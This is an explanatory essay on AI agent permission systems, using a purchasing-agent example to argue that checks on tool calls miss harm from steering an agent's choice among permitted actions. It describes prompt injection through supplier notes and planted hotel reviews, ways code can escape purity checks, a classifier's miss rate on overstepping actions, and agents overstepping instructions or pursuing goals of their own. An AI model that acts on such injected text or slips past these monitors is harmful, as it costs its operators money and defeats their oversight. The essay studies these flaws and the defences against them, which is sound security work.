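# Why permission systems that check only an agent's effects miss harm done through its decisions

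## What an effect-based permission system checks

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by calling tools, for example to send messages, edit files, query databases or make payments. A permission system decides which calls to allow. Many check only which tool is called, with what arguments and on whose authority. They don't check the agent's reasoning for choosing that call over another, so an agent can do harm by choosing badly among the actions it is permitted to take.

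Suppose a company's agent buys a machine part 20 times in a year. It may order from four approved suppliers and spend up to $10,000 per order. Supplier A charges $9,000 for the part, B $9,200, C $9,500 and D $9,900, on otherwise equal terms. If the agent buys from D every time, all 20 orders pass every check, because D is approved and $9,900 is under the limit. The company overpays by $900 per order compared with buying from A, but the permission log shows no violations in either case.

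Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, writes that "authorization to spend is not authorization to judge" and gives a consumer example. A family gives an agent $5,000 to plan a holiday. The agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and it accepts a counteroffer from the airline's own agent that quietly drops the checked bags. The family had authorized every payment, and the merchants delivered what the agent ordered.

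For now, human approval covers some of this gap. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which launched in November 2026, still requires a person to approve each purchase, though Wagman expects that requirement to go. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) already has a mode for purchases with no human present. The user approves constraints in advance, and the agent later chooses a particular checkout. AP2 calls the record of these constraints an "open mandate", and it can include a budget and a list of allowed payment instruments. The purchasing agent's four suppliers and $10,000 limit are constraints of the same kind.

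### Where the check sits

An agent works in a loop. For one of the 20 orders it runs roughly like this:

1. The model reads its context, which holds the company's instructions and the results of earlier tool calls, including four quotes and whatever notes the suppliers attached.
2. It reasons about them, usually in text.
3. It proposes a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool and its arguments: place an order, supplier D, $9,900.
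4. The permission system checks the proposed call and allows it, denies it or refers it to a person.
5. If the answer is yes, the software around the model executes the call and the order goes out.
6. The result, a confirmation or a refusal, enters the context, and the loop starts again.

By step 4 the agent has already chosen, and the check usually receives little more than a tool name and some arguments.

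An *effect* is an action that changes or reveals something outside the agent's own computation, such as a payment, a message or a file write. McCann (2026) uses the word in nearly the same sense in *The Two Boundaries*. The definition includes revealing because even fetching a web page can leak private data. McCann describes an agent that puts the result of a database query into a web address and passes the address to its browsing tool, which sends the data out when it fetches the page.

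Everything else the agent does, including comparing quotes and picking the next effect, is an *effect-free step*. Some programming languages can guarantee that a step has no effects. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), agents write their actions as Scala code, and the compiler rejects code that would process classified data with a function able to write a file or open a network connection. The guarantee covers only the function's effects, so a function that ignores all four quotes and always returns "supplier D" would satisfy it.

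The *permitted set* is the set of effects that the permission system would allow at a given moment, including doing nothing. For a purchasing agent with one part to buy, the set has five options: an order from A, B, C or D, or no order. Doing nothing is included because no check on outgoing calls prevents it, and a production line without parts can cost more than any of these orders. *Steering* means changing which member of the permitted set the agent picks. Someone who steers the agent from A to D has not bypassed the permission system, which has worked as its owner configured it. McCann, who wants every effect to pass through a single enforced boundary, concedes that such a boundary will apply a bad policy as reliably as a good one.

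Tightening the policy to "cheapest supplier only" would require checking all four quotes, not just the order. The company also presumably wanted an agent because price is not the only thing that matters. In some weeks, D may be the only supplier that can deliver by Friday. A policy that leaves room for that judgment would again permit several orders.

### What current products look at

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells one of the purest examples of an effect-based permission system. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a gateway outside the agent's code that intercepts the agent's requests to tools. In a worked example from AWS, the gateway extracts the user's identity, the requested tool, the gateway the request came through and the arguments from each request, and adds tags from the user's login token. Rules written in a language called Cedar then determine whether the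 request is allowed. One sample rule in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* lets a user named John, and nobody else, issue refunds of less than $500. The gateway denies any request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a request overrides any rule that permits it.

The result of a Cedar rule depends only on those extracted facts. Another sample from AWS permits transfers below $10,000, which is close to the purchasing agent's limit. A rule like it would check for an authorized user, a payment tool and an amount. The call's arguments don't include the three quotes that the agent passed over or the note that came with D's quote. The rule always gives the same result for the same facts, and clever text can't change that result, but those facts aren't enough to distinguish a good order from a poor one.

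The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which agents reach tools from many vendors, supplies coarser information. In a post from March, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) explain the four marks that a vendor can put on a tool:

| Mark | Question it answers | Value if the vendor leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Does the tool leave its environment unmodified? | No |
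| Destructive | If it modifies things, can it destroy rather than only add? | Yes |
| Idempotent | Is it safe to repeat the call with the same arguments? | No |
| Open-world | Does it deal with outside entities? | Yes |

An agent program might skip the confirmation prompt for a read-only tool and show a warning before a destructive one. The maintainers acknowledge that the marks are only hints and have limits. A dishonest vendor can mark a tool read-only even if it deletes files, so programs following the standard should distrust marks from untrusted vendors, and anyone who needs a guarantee should use network controls or a sandbox (a closed-off environment for running commands). The marks have a more basic limit for the purchasing agent. They describe the tool rather than each call, so an ordering tool carries the same four marks whether the order goes to A or to D.

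The maintainers add that a tool's risk depends on what else is in the session. A tool that searches email becomes a way to steal data when the same agent also reads hostile web pages and can send data out. Odersky and colleagues similarly criticize allowlists and confirmation prompts because an agent can read a secret in one permitted step and leak it in a later one. Those checks fail because they don't connect the two effects, whereas the purchasing agent's failure needs only one.

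OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers of checks for its coding agent, Codex. A sandbox limits where commands can write and whether they can reach the network, and an approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask. In the standard preset, Codex reads files, edits them and runs commands inside the working folder without asking, but it asks before editing files elsewhere or using the network. Calls to outside tools marked destructive always need approval. Users can delegate approvals to a reviewer agent, but OpenAI says the reviewer does not run for routine actions that the sandbox already allows. So if Codex picks the worse of two ways to write a function, these checks do not evaluate that choice.

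Claude Code has a check that considers more than the tool and its arguments. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six modes, from a manual one that lets the agent read files but requires approval for most other actions, to one that bypasses nearly all checks. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, decides what to approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that new sessions on several of its paid plans would start in auto mode from August 14, 2026. Human approval had become something of a formality by then, since users accepted 93% of the prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

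Auto mode first applies the user's own allow, ask and deny rules. It then allows reads and edits inside the working folder, with exceptions for sensitive files, and sends whatever remains to the classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls apart from read-only lookups, and the project's standing instructions. It does not receive the agent's reasoning or, usually, the results that tools returned. Anthropic removed the reasoning because an agent could use it to persuade the classifier to approve an action it should block, and the tool results because they can contain hostile text.

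This classifier receives the user's messages, so it can compare an action with what the user asked for, which the sample Cedar rules and the MCP marks don't allow. A similar design would still do little for the purchasing company. Suppose an employee wrote "buy from the cheapest supplier" and the agent orders from D. The quotes arrived as tool results, so the classifier doesn't receive A's $9,000 quote unless a developer has arranged to pass it along. Anthropic's designers have dealt with the same problem in deletions. When the agent tries to force-delete a folder whose name came only from earlier command output, the classifier cannot verify the target, so by default it blocks the deletion until someone gives the exact path. That caution is sensible for deletions, but applied to prices it would block every order, because every price comes from a quote.

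Anthropic's test suggests that judging intent is hard even with access to the user's messages. The classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. The sample is small, but in most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the dangerous action but misjudged whether the user had consented to it.

### Explicit and implicit flow

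The supplier's note can decide an order even when nothing in the order shows its influence. Data is *trusted* if it comes from someone entitled to direct the agent, here the company and its staff, and *untrusted* if an outsider could have written it, as with web pages, incoming email and suppliers' notes.

Untrusted data can affect an order in two ways. In an *explicit flow*, the agent copies or computes the data into an effect's arguments. If the agent takes a bank account number from D's note and puts it into a payment, a check on arguments has something to catch, since it can compare the number with the account on file. In an *implicit flow*, the data influences which effect happens, or whether one happens at all, without appearing in the arguments. Four lines are enough to show it:

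```
if "urgent" in supplier_note:
    order(supplier="D", amount=9900)
else:
    order(supplier="A", amount=9000)
```

The company's programmer wrote the arguments of both orders as constants. A checker that inspects those arguments will find no trace of the note, even though the note decided which order was placed.

A language model has no such line. It processes the note together with the quotes and its instructions, and any of them may affect the choice, so every call it makes after reading the note may carry an implicit flow from it. Odersky and colleagues' system blocks actions for which the agent holds no capability, or right of access, but they state that it does not keep untrusted text from influencing the agent. The purchasing agent holds the capability to order from D, so the system permits that order even if the note influenced it.

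Influence alone does not make a decision bad. A good buyer pays attention to a note reporting that the part has a safety defect. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish evidence that supports a conclusion from material that merely influenced it in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of ways to record how agents reach their results. The word "urgent" from a seller probably belongs in the second category, but in a message from the company's production manager it might be an excellent reason to pay $900 more.

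### Three sources of a harmful choice

Text from an outsider can lead to a bad order. Security researchers use the term *prompt injection* for planting instructions in material that the agent will read. D's note may not look like an attack, since suppliers also write "urgent" in good faith.

The model might also have leanings of its own, such as favoring a familiar brand or whichever supplier comes last in the list, without anyone prompting it to. Anthropic distinguishes overeagerness, where the agent tries to help but takes more initiative than the user wanted, from misalignment, where it pursues a goal of its own, but both begin inside the model. Wagman adds that once an agent's platform earns fees or advertising money from merchants, the agent has a conflict of interest that its user cannot see.

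The agent can also make an honest mistake without anyone manipulating it. It might misread a delivery table, conclude that A, B and C are out of stock, and order from D.

All three causes can end in the same call, supplier D at $9,900, and an effect-based check treats them alike. This helps when the check blocks a call, because, as Anthropic says of its classifier, blocking a dangerous action works whatever produced it. But if the check allows the call, it allows it for all three causes. Defenses that track untrusted data can help with the supplier's note, but they have nothing to track when the model simply prefers D.

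### Four positions on what to check

One view is that a permission system should check only effects, because a thought that never becomes an effect changes nothing in the world. A stricter view would keep untrusted data from influencing the decision, so that rewording a supplier's note could not change the order. Security researchers call this property noninterference. A less strict view would let untrusted data influence the decision but cap the number of different outcomes it can cause, so that its influence can be measured in bits. A fourth view is that the system should check the decision itself, for instance by testing whether the agent would still have picked D if the note had not contained the word "urgent".

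## The case for checking effects and leaving reasoning alone

A bad argument in an agent's reasoning harms nobody until it leads to a payment, a message or some other effect. A permission system that checks every effect before it happens therefore has a chance to stop any harmful act, whatever led to it, and it keeps working when the company switches to another model. Anyone judging the reasoning itself would have to interpret free-form text and would sometimes get it wrong.

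McCann, whose company Mashin builds a system for running AI workflows, has developed this view in the most detail. In a group of papers from April 2026, McCann argues that checks on effects can be complete in a way that checks on behavior cannot. The argument starts from a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953.

### What no algorithm can decide

Rice's theorem applies to any property of a program's behavior that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can examine an arbitrary program and always determine correctly whether it has the property. One such property is whether the program will ever order from an unapproved supplier. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "order", which a search can easily settle.

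Suppose a vendor sells the purchasing company a checker that reports correctly, for any program, whether that program will ever order from supplier E, who is not on the approved list. For any program P that only computes, the company could write a longer program that runs P to the end and then orders from E. The longer program orders from E if and only if P finishes, so the company could use the checker to find out whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program, so the vendor's checker can't exist.

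McCann applies the theorem by treating an agent as a function that takes inputs and returns an output and a trace of its effects. Whether the trace complies with the policy is then a property of the function's behavior, and the theorem covers any policy between "allow everything" and "deny everything". So no algorithm can decide compliance for every program in a general-purpose language such as Python.

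The theorem doesn't show that examining an agent's reasons is futile, though it is a good reason to distrust anyone who promises a perfect review of agent programs. It rules out a checker that is right about every program, but a checker that rejects some harmless programs can still be right about every program it approves. Compilers routinely work this way. McCann accepts that restricted languages can make the question decidable, and that an agent with limited tools and steps has a finite number of possible runs, though usually far too many to check. The theorem is also about judging in advance everything a program might do, which is much harder than examining one decision an agent has just made.

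A declared request for an effect avoids the problem. "Place an order, supplier D, $9,900" is a short piece of data, and a gateway can check the supplier against a list and the amount against a limit, however complicated the program behind the request is. The checks are also fast. In McCann's measurements, an operation took a median of 0.23 milliseconds with the checks and 0.24 without them, so they made no visible difference.

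### Programs that can only ask

This helps only if every effect has to go through a declared request. McCann therefore splits the system in two. The code that computes has no instructions for sending, writing or paying, and can only return a description of the effect it requests. A single interpreter receives every description, checks it, and either performs the effect or blocks it. Databases and operating systems have long used a similar split. For example, a program sends a query to the database instead of accessing the disk itself.

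Under this arrangement, the checks cover every effect that a program can express. McCann calls this property "coterminous governance" and contrasts it with monitors added afterwards. If such a monitor has an independent 1% chance of missing each action, the chance that it misses at least one of 100 actions is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real actions aren't independent, but an attacker who looks for actions the monitor misses would probably do better than chance.

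The argument now depends on the premise that the computing code cannot act. McCann (2026), in *Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors*, shows how easily this premise fails on the BEAM, the virtual machine that runs Mashin's system. A module that imports no networking code can assemble the name of the built-in web client from text fragments while it runs, then call it. It could also evaluate a string as code or start an outside process. Rice's theorem again limits any scan for such tricks, because "never performs an effect" is itself a property of behavior.

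So McCann removes the code's means of causing effects instead of looking for misuse. The code compiles to WebAssembly, a bytecode format in which a module can call only the outside functions that it lists and its host supplies. The host supplies only functions without effects. A signed certificate ties the approved list of functions to that exact file, and verifying the certificate takes about 40 microseconds.

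This is a form of *capability security*. A capability is an unforgeable token that gives its holder the right to use a resource, and a program without the token cannot use that resource. McCann traces the idea to work by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn in 1966 and by Mark Miller in 2006. It fits with the principle of *least privilege*, that a program should hold only the rights its job requires. The purchasing agent would hold a capability for ordering parts but not, for example, one for reading payroll files.

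### The machine-checked model

In *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance*, McCann (2026) turns the argument into a mathematical model and proves its main safety results in Rocq, a program that checks every step of a proof. The full development has 454 theorems, all proved without gaps.

The model represents a program as an *interaction tree*. *Interaction Trees* (Xia, Zakowski and colleagues, 2019) introduced this structure for programs that exchange information with their surroundings and may never stop. Each node ends the program with a value, takes a silent internal step, or requests something from outside. A request node also carries a function, called the continuation, that gives the rest of the tree for each possible answer. One of the paper's examples is a program that keeps requesting numbers until it receives a 9. Its tree includes the case where no 9 ever arrives and the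 program runs forever.

Here is the purchasing agent, simplified, in the same form:

```
request: ask the model which supplier to use (quotes and notes attached)
  answer "A"     ->  request: order(A, 9000)  ->  end
  answer "B"     ->  request: order(B, 9200)  ->  end
  answer "C"     ->  request: order(C, 9500)  ->  end
  answer "D"     ->  request: order(D, 9900)  ->  end
  answer "none"  ->  end
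```

D's note goes out with the first request. After that, its only trace is which answer comes back and therefore which branch the program follows.

Next comes an operator, written G, that wraps each effect in checks. Call the code that performs effects the *handler*, h. For every request, the wrapped version G(h) does the following:

1. It checks the trust level of the requesting code, its permissions and whether the request fits the current phase of the run, and then runs any extra checks that the owner has attached.
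2. If a check fails, the program enters an endless silent loop and the effect never happens.
3. If all of them pass, h performs the effect.
4. Three more stages apply guardrails to the result, record what happened and broadcast a notice of it.
5. The result goes back to the program, which continues along the matching branch.

To state what safety means, McCann uses a yes-or-no flag. The flag starts at "no", a check turns it to "yes", and an effect counts as safe only while the flag is at "yes". A short lemma confirms that a program performing an effect with no check beforehand fails this test, so the definition does exclude something. The safety theorem then covers every handler h and every program t:

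```
gov_safe(no, interp(G(h), t))
```

This means that running t under G(h) never produces an effect before a check. The proof goes through the tree node by node. Endings and silent steps produce no effects, and each request expands into the five-step sequence above, where the checks come before the effect. Because a tree can be infinite, the proof uses coinduction, which shows that each step preserves safety without needing a last step. The result also extends to agents that supervise other agents, since a supervisor is a tree of the same type.

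The guarantee is strong because it covers every program, including programs that nobody has written yet and programs whose author is trying to cheat. It also covers a version of the purchasing agent that orders from D regardless of the model's answer, and that version gets the same guarantee as the original.

The definition, as McCann prints it, sets the flag to "yes" after any check, even one that ends in a refusal. On its own, it would accept a program that requested permission, was refused and wrote the file anyway. The operator G prevents this by sending refused requests into the loop. *Algebraic Semantics of Governed Execution* (McCann, 2026) gives a stricter definition in which a refusal sets the flag to "no".

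McCann (2026), in *Effect-Transparent Governance for AI Workflow Architectures*, uses a second theorem, *semantic transparency*, to show that wrapping a program in checks doesn't change what it does when every check passes. Once the checks themselves are removed from the record, the governed run has the same effects in the same order, and the same returned value, as the run without governance. The two runs may differ only in silent steps. A refused run never returns, so it can't return a wrong value. The checks therefore can't corrupt permitted work, but they also leave a steered order untouched if the policy permits it.

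These theorems are about a model, so they apply to Mashin's running software only if the software matches it. McCann tested the match on more than 70,000 random inputs. The 188th exposed a bug. The specification allowed a command that the software refused, because two parts of the software used different names for the same permission. After a fix, the tests found no disagreement. This bug blocked a legitimate command, but a similar naming error could presumably also let a forbidden one through. According to the paper's list of limitations, the tests compared the specification with a reference interpreter, so the deployed system may still differ from the specification. The guarantee also assumes that no effect escapes through a side channel or faulty hardware.

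Most agent frameworks mix computing and acting freely. McCann says their owners would have to rebuild them to separate the two, since nobody can add that separation later as a library.

### What happens when the agent consults a model

McCann's system treats asking a language model a question as an effect, and does the same for reading or writing stored memory. McCann lists 14 types of request, which include model calls and memory operations along with web requests, file operations and database queries. This makes sense, since a question to a hosted model sends text outside the system. It might also seem to bring the agent's reasoning under the permission system.

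It does so only in a limited sense. The policies that McCann formalizes have two basic tests, which check whether code at a given trust level may use a given capability and whether one trust level is at least as high as another. A policy can combine these with "and", "or" and "not". For a model call, they determine whether the code may query a model, but not what the model answers or what the program does with the answer. They don't cover amounts either, so the company's $10,000 limit would have to be one of the extra checks.

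McCann has six trust levels, from "untrusted" to "system", and model access is the only capability untrusted code can have. The theory doesn't constrain the model's answers, and the guardrail stage doesn't either, at least in the printed definition of G, which discards that stage's outcome and returns the result regardless.

McCann's rules for combining programs show why a check on effects misses the agent's choice. Pure computation needs no capabilities. A program that tests a condition and then runs one of two branches needs whatever capabilities the two branches need, and the test adds nothing. The earlier four-line program, which orders from D if the supplier's note contains "urgent" and from A otherwise, needs the capability for placing orders. A version that always orders from A needs exactly the same capability, so the implicit flow from the note to the choice between A and D requires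 no capability of its own.

McCann proves a related limit on what such checks can detect. Two small programs begin with the same kind of memory request, then one stops while the other loops forever. A check that examines only the request treats them alike. This limit comes from making each check simple enough to always give an answer.

None of this contradicts what the papers try to prove. McCann limits the claim to effects and says that governing intent, or what an agent plans, needs a different framework. The theorems also don't guarantee that the policy is correct.

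### TACIT: types that track what code can reach

Odersky and colleagues move the check earlier, before the code runs. Their system, TACIT (Tracked Agent Capabilities in Types), compiles the Scala code that an agent writes and refuses to run it if the compiler finds a violation. Rice's theorem allows this because the compiler's check is conservative and may reject a harmless program.

In an ordinary typed language, a value's type specifies what kind of thing it is, such as a number or a piece of text. TACIT relies on an experimental Scala feature called capture checking, which adds to the type a list of the capabilities the value might use. A function that counts the characters in a text needs no capabilities and has the type `String -> Int`. A function that writes a text to the file `f` has the type `String ->{f} Unit`, where `{f}` means that it can access `f`. A function with no capabilities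 on its list is *pure*, which means it can compute a result but cannot write to files, send messages or make payments.

Purity is what lets an agent work on secrets. When the agent reads a protected file, TACIT returns the text inside a wrapper named `Classified`. The wrapper's `map` operation applies a function to the hidden text and wraps the result again, and it accepts only pure functions:

```
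val contract = readClassified("contract.txt")

contract.map(text => text.length)          // accepted
contract.map(text => outbox.write(text))   // rejected: can reach outbox
```

If the agent prints the wrapped result, it gets back a row of asterisks, while the user's screen shows the real value. Some tasks, such as summarizing a contract, need a model to read the secret. For those, the agent can pass the wrapped text to a separate model that the owner trusts, and the summary comes back wrapped too. This way, the cloud model that runs the agent writes a program for handling the contract without receiving its text.

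Odersky and colleagues also apply least privilege to ordinary files and networks. A program requests access to one folder, or to a named list of hosts, for the length of one block of code. The compiler rejects code that would carry the access out of that block. It also disables the Scala features, such as unchecked type conversions, that could be used to hide which capabilities code holds.

### TACIT's experiments

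For their main safety test, Odersky and colleagues built a small software project with a folder of secrets, including access keys and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 legitimate tasks with each of 10 prompt injections of increasing sophistication, for 120 trials. In another 11 trials, a malicious user either asked for the secrets outright or posed as someone entitled to them, such as an administrator handling an emergency. They ran each trial twice, once with the secrets in wrappers and once with the secrets as plain text. They counted a trial as secure if no secret appeared in the agent's output.

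| Model | Secrets | Secure under injection (120 trials) | Secure with malicious user (11 trials) | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Wrapped | 100% | 100% | 99.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Plain | 100% | 81.8% | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Wrapped | 100% | 100% | 90.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Plain | 97.5% | 27.3% | 88.3% |

With plain text, security depended on the model. MiniMax M2.5 gave up secrets to 8 of the 11 malicious users and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 2. With wrappers, neither model leaked anything. The test measures the property that the types are meant to guarantee, so these perfect scores are evidence that the implementation works. The completion rates are more informative, since a system that blocked everything would also have leaked nothing. Claude's lower completion rate with plain text may be an accident of the set-up, because it often ran out of time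 or turns and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection.

Odersky and colleagues also ran TACIT on AgentDojo, a standard prompt injection benchmark with tasks in banking, office work, Slack and travel. They tested two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, against 963 attacks each, and one attack succeeded. The totals don't separate attacks the compiler stopped from attacks the model ignored. Task completion ranged from 40% to 69% across the models and domains.

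In the one successful attack, a user asked the agent to book hotel A, and the attacker had planted praise for hotel B in A's reviews. The agent correctly booked A but quoted the reviews to the user, and the benchmark counted the mention of B as a win for the attacker. Odersky and colleagues fairly reply that this was not a hole in the type system, since public reviews are allowed to reach the user. But a traveler who reads the planted praise may well pick B next time, and that would not violate any rule about secrets or access.

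Further experiments tested whether writing typed Scala makes agents perform worse. On a customer-service benchmark with airline and retail tasks, three models each scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. Odersky and colleagues credit the clearer data formats and the compiler's error messages. At most 8% of the code snippets on these tasks needed another attempt after a compiler error. On a set of real software bugs, MiniMax M2.5 fixed 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it. Writing typed Scala therefore seems to do little harm to agents' performance, at least on work like this.

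TACIT's stated limits are close to McCann's. Odersky and colleagues do not try to prevent wrong answers or errors of logic. A program could still leak a bit of a secret through its running time, and the compiler cannot control outside commands that the agent starts. Untrusted text can still influence which action the agent chooses among those it holds capabilities for.

### Does real harm need a forbidden effect?

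Odersky and colleagues need a premise to treat that last limit as tolerable. They state that any prompt injection "that causes real harm" must eventually either send private data somewhere it may not go or trigger a capability that the agent did not have.

The purchasing agent is a counterexample. When D's note persuades it to pay $900 more than A charges, the company loses money even though no private data leaks and the agent uses only a capability it already holds. The premise is unobjectionable if it only defines the attacks TACIT is meant to address. But if losing money to a manipulated purchase counts as real harm, the premise is false as a claim about all real harm.

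A defender of effect checks can reasonably answer that the company granted too much. If it didn't want orders from D at $9,900, it should not have given the agent a capability that included them. Every harmful purchase is an effect, so some tighter policy would have blocked it. On this view, the company applied least privilege poorly and should shrink the set of permitted actions.

Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, show how precisely a system can check effects. Before the agent reads any outside text, a separate model turns the user's request into a narrow set of permissions. If the user asks the agent to pay $100 to a company called BillPay, the permission covers one payment of $100 to BillPay. A planted instruction to pay $100 to someone called Mallory fails, even though it uses the same tool. A second payment to BillPay also fails, because the first used up the permission.

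On AgentDojo, with the model Qwen3-max, ToolFence cut the share of successful attacks from 21.2% to zero, while completion of ordinary tasks fell only from 66.3% to 64.3%. Multi-step attacks were harder to stop. On a benchmark of these, Li and colleagues reduced the success rate from 76.3% to 29.4%.

For the purchasing company, the outcome depends on whether the employee or the agent chooses the supplier. If an employee writes "buy the part from A for $9,000", ToolFence can fix the supplier and price, so the agent can place only that order or none. D can no longer win the sale through its note. But in that case the employee has already compared the quotes, and the agent only places the order.

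If the employee writes "get quotes and buy from the best supplier", there is no name to pin. Li and colleagues have two settings for such cases. The value of a "derived" argument must appear in the output of a particular tool, while the agent may choose any value for a "free" argument. All four suppliers appear in the quotes, so D passes under either setting.

The company could write a better rule, such as one that rejects any order more than 5% above the lowest quote. With A at $9,000, the limit is $9,450, so only A and B qualify, and the most the agent can waste on an order drops from $900 to $200. Many companies would be wise to adopt such a rule, but no rule of this kind makes the agent place an order, so a persuasive note could still stop it from buying anything.

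The rule also blocks D in the week when only D can deliver by Friday. Allowing that order would require an exception based on delivery dates, stock levels or other facts relevant to the choice. Much of that information comes from the suppliers. If the exception relies on D's note as evidence that the others are out of stock, D's text can influence the permission system as well as the agent.

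## The case for keeping untrusted data out of the decision

If a rule kept outsiders' text out of the decision altogether, the company would not have to judge whether "urgent" in D's note is an attack or an honest remark.

Security researchers worked out this rule between 1976 and 1982, mainly to protect secrets on shared computers. Current systems for AI agents still use most of what they wrote.

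### From protecting secrets to protecting decisions

In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), Dorothy Denning gave each piece of data a security class and specified which classes information could flow between. If a program combines two pieces of data, the result gets the least restrictive class that is at least as restrictive as both. A report that draws on a public price list and a secret budget is therefore secret. Mathematicians call this class the *join* of the two original classes, written ⊔. A *lattice* is an ordered set in which any two members have a join and a greatest lower bound. Denning also distinguished explicit flows from implicit ones.

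In *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (1977), Dorothy and Peter Denning then showed how a compiler could check a program before it runs. For an assignment, the compiler compares the class of the data with the class of the variable that receives it. For an "if" statement, it also compares the class of the condition with the class of every variable that either branch changes. A program that sets a public variable to 1 if a secret is true and to 0 otherwise fails this check, even though neither 1 nor 0 is secret.

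Systems protect secrets by stopping secret data from reaching public places. In *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), Kenneth Biba reversed this approach to protect integrity, stopping unreliable data from reaching places that people rely on. One of his policies, the low-water mark, fits agents closely. A program starts at a high integrity level, drops to the lowest level of anything it reads, and then can't modify anything above that level. Under this policy, a purchasing agent would lose the right to place orders as soon as it read a supplier's note.

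All of these are rules for handling labels. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer, 1982) defined what such rules should achieve, a property it called *noninterference*. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second can observe. To test this, take the full history of commands, delete the first group's, and run the rest. The second group should get exactly the same outputs.

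### The definition for integrity

For an agent, the protected outputs are its effects, and the restricted inputs are whatever outsiders wrote. Let a starting state s contain all the data that the agent might read, with an *integrity label* on each item, either T for trusted or U for untrusted. Write s1 =T s2 if two states have the same trusted data, however much their untrusted data differs. Let act(P, s) be the list of protected effects, with their arguments, that program P performs when it starts from s. P satisfies noninterference for integrity if

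```
for all s1 and s2:   if s1 =T s2   then   act(P, s1) = act(P, s2)
```

Two states, s1 and s2, are identical except that D's note contains the word "urgent" only in s1. The four-line program orders from D in s1 and from A in s2, so it fails noninterference. A program that always orders from D passes, however much money it wastes, because noninterference concerns who can influence a decision, not whether the decision is good.

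The definition also rules out an agent that buys from the cheapest supplier, because the suppliers write the quotes. If A raises its price to $10,000, B becomes the cheapest and gets the order, which is what the company wants. To allow this, the company needs *endorsement*, a deliberate, rule-governed decision to treat some untrusted data as trusted. The company might endorse the price in each quote after checking that the price is a number and that the quote came from the right supplier, but leave the notes untrusted. A supplier could then win the order with a lower price but not with a persuasive note.

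### Tracing the "urgent" program

The simplest way to enforce the definition is to put labels on data and check them before each effect. Security researchers call this *taint tracking*. It misses the flow in the four-line program, as a trace shows. Here is the program again, with a fifth line that runs after either order:

```
1  if "urgent" in supplier_note:
2      order(supplier="D", amount=9900)
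3  else:
4      order(supplier="A", amount=9000)
5  log("ordering step finished")
```

The note is labeled U, and the constants that the company's programmer wrote are labeled T. An order must be labeled T. If only data has labels, an order's label is the join of its arguments' labels. The alternative adds a *context label*, the label of everything that has influenced the current decision, and joins it to the label of every effect.

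| Line | Labels on data only | With a context label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The result of the test is U, but no argument uses it | The result is U, so the context label rises from T to U |
| 2 | "D" and 9900 are T, so the order goes out | T ⊔ U = U, so the check refuses the order |
| 4 | "A" and 9000 are T, so the order goes out | T ⊔ U = U, so the check refuses the order |
| 5 | The text is T, so the program writes it | The context label is back at T, so the program writes it |

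Each time the program runs, it executes either line 2 or line 4. Line 5 runs whatever the result of the test, assuming a refused order doesn't stop the program. The note therefore doesn't affect whether line 5 runs, and the context label can fall again. Programming-language researchers call the context label the program-counter label, after the part of a processor that tracks the next instruction.

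The check also refuses the order from A, even though that order is harmless, because if it refused only the order from D, what the company did would still depend on the note. The company would order nothing if the note contained "urgent" and would order from A if it didn't.

### When the condition is a whole conversation

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a conversation with a language model as a sequence of prompts and responses in which the model generates each response from everything before it. In the terms of the trace, the whole conversation, including D's note, is the condition of the "if". The branch never ends, so the conversation has no equivalent of line 5.

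*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) argues that a model can't reliably set the note aside, because it can't verify that a given part of its input came from a trusted source. A text's position in the input gives the model a statistical hint about its source, but persuasive hostile text can imitate or override such hints. The safe assumption is that one untrusted message makes every later reply untrusted.

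### How FIDES applies the labels

Costa, Köpf and colleagues built FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System) on that assumption at Microsoft (*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025). In May 2026 Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026).

Each label in FIDES has an integrity part, which is T or U, and a confidentiality part, which lists the people who may read the data. When the agent combines data, only people who may read every source may read the result. If Ann and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Carla another, only Ben may read a text that draws on both. Messages from the user and the developer normally start out as trusted and public. Tools label the data they return and can label each field separately, so an email's sender address might be T if the mail server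 has authenticated it, while the body is U.

FIDES needs a *planner*, the program around the model that decides at each turn whether to query the model, call a tool or finish. With the simplest planner that Costa and colleagues describe, the labels move through the agent's loop like this:

1. A message arrives with a label, and the planner adds it to the conversation. The conversation's new label is the join of its old label and the message's.
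2. The planner sends the conversation to the model. The reply gets the conversation's label.
3. If the reply asks for a tool call, the choice of tool and all its arguments get the label of the reply.
4. The system compares these labels with the policy for that tool, and runs the tool only if they comply.
5. The tool's result gets the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and all the data that the tool read. Anything the tool writes gets the same label, and the loop starts again.

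The conversation's label is thus the context label, and it never falls.

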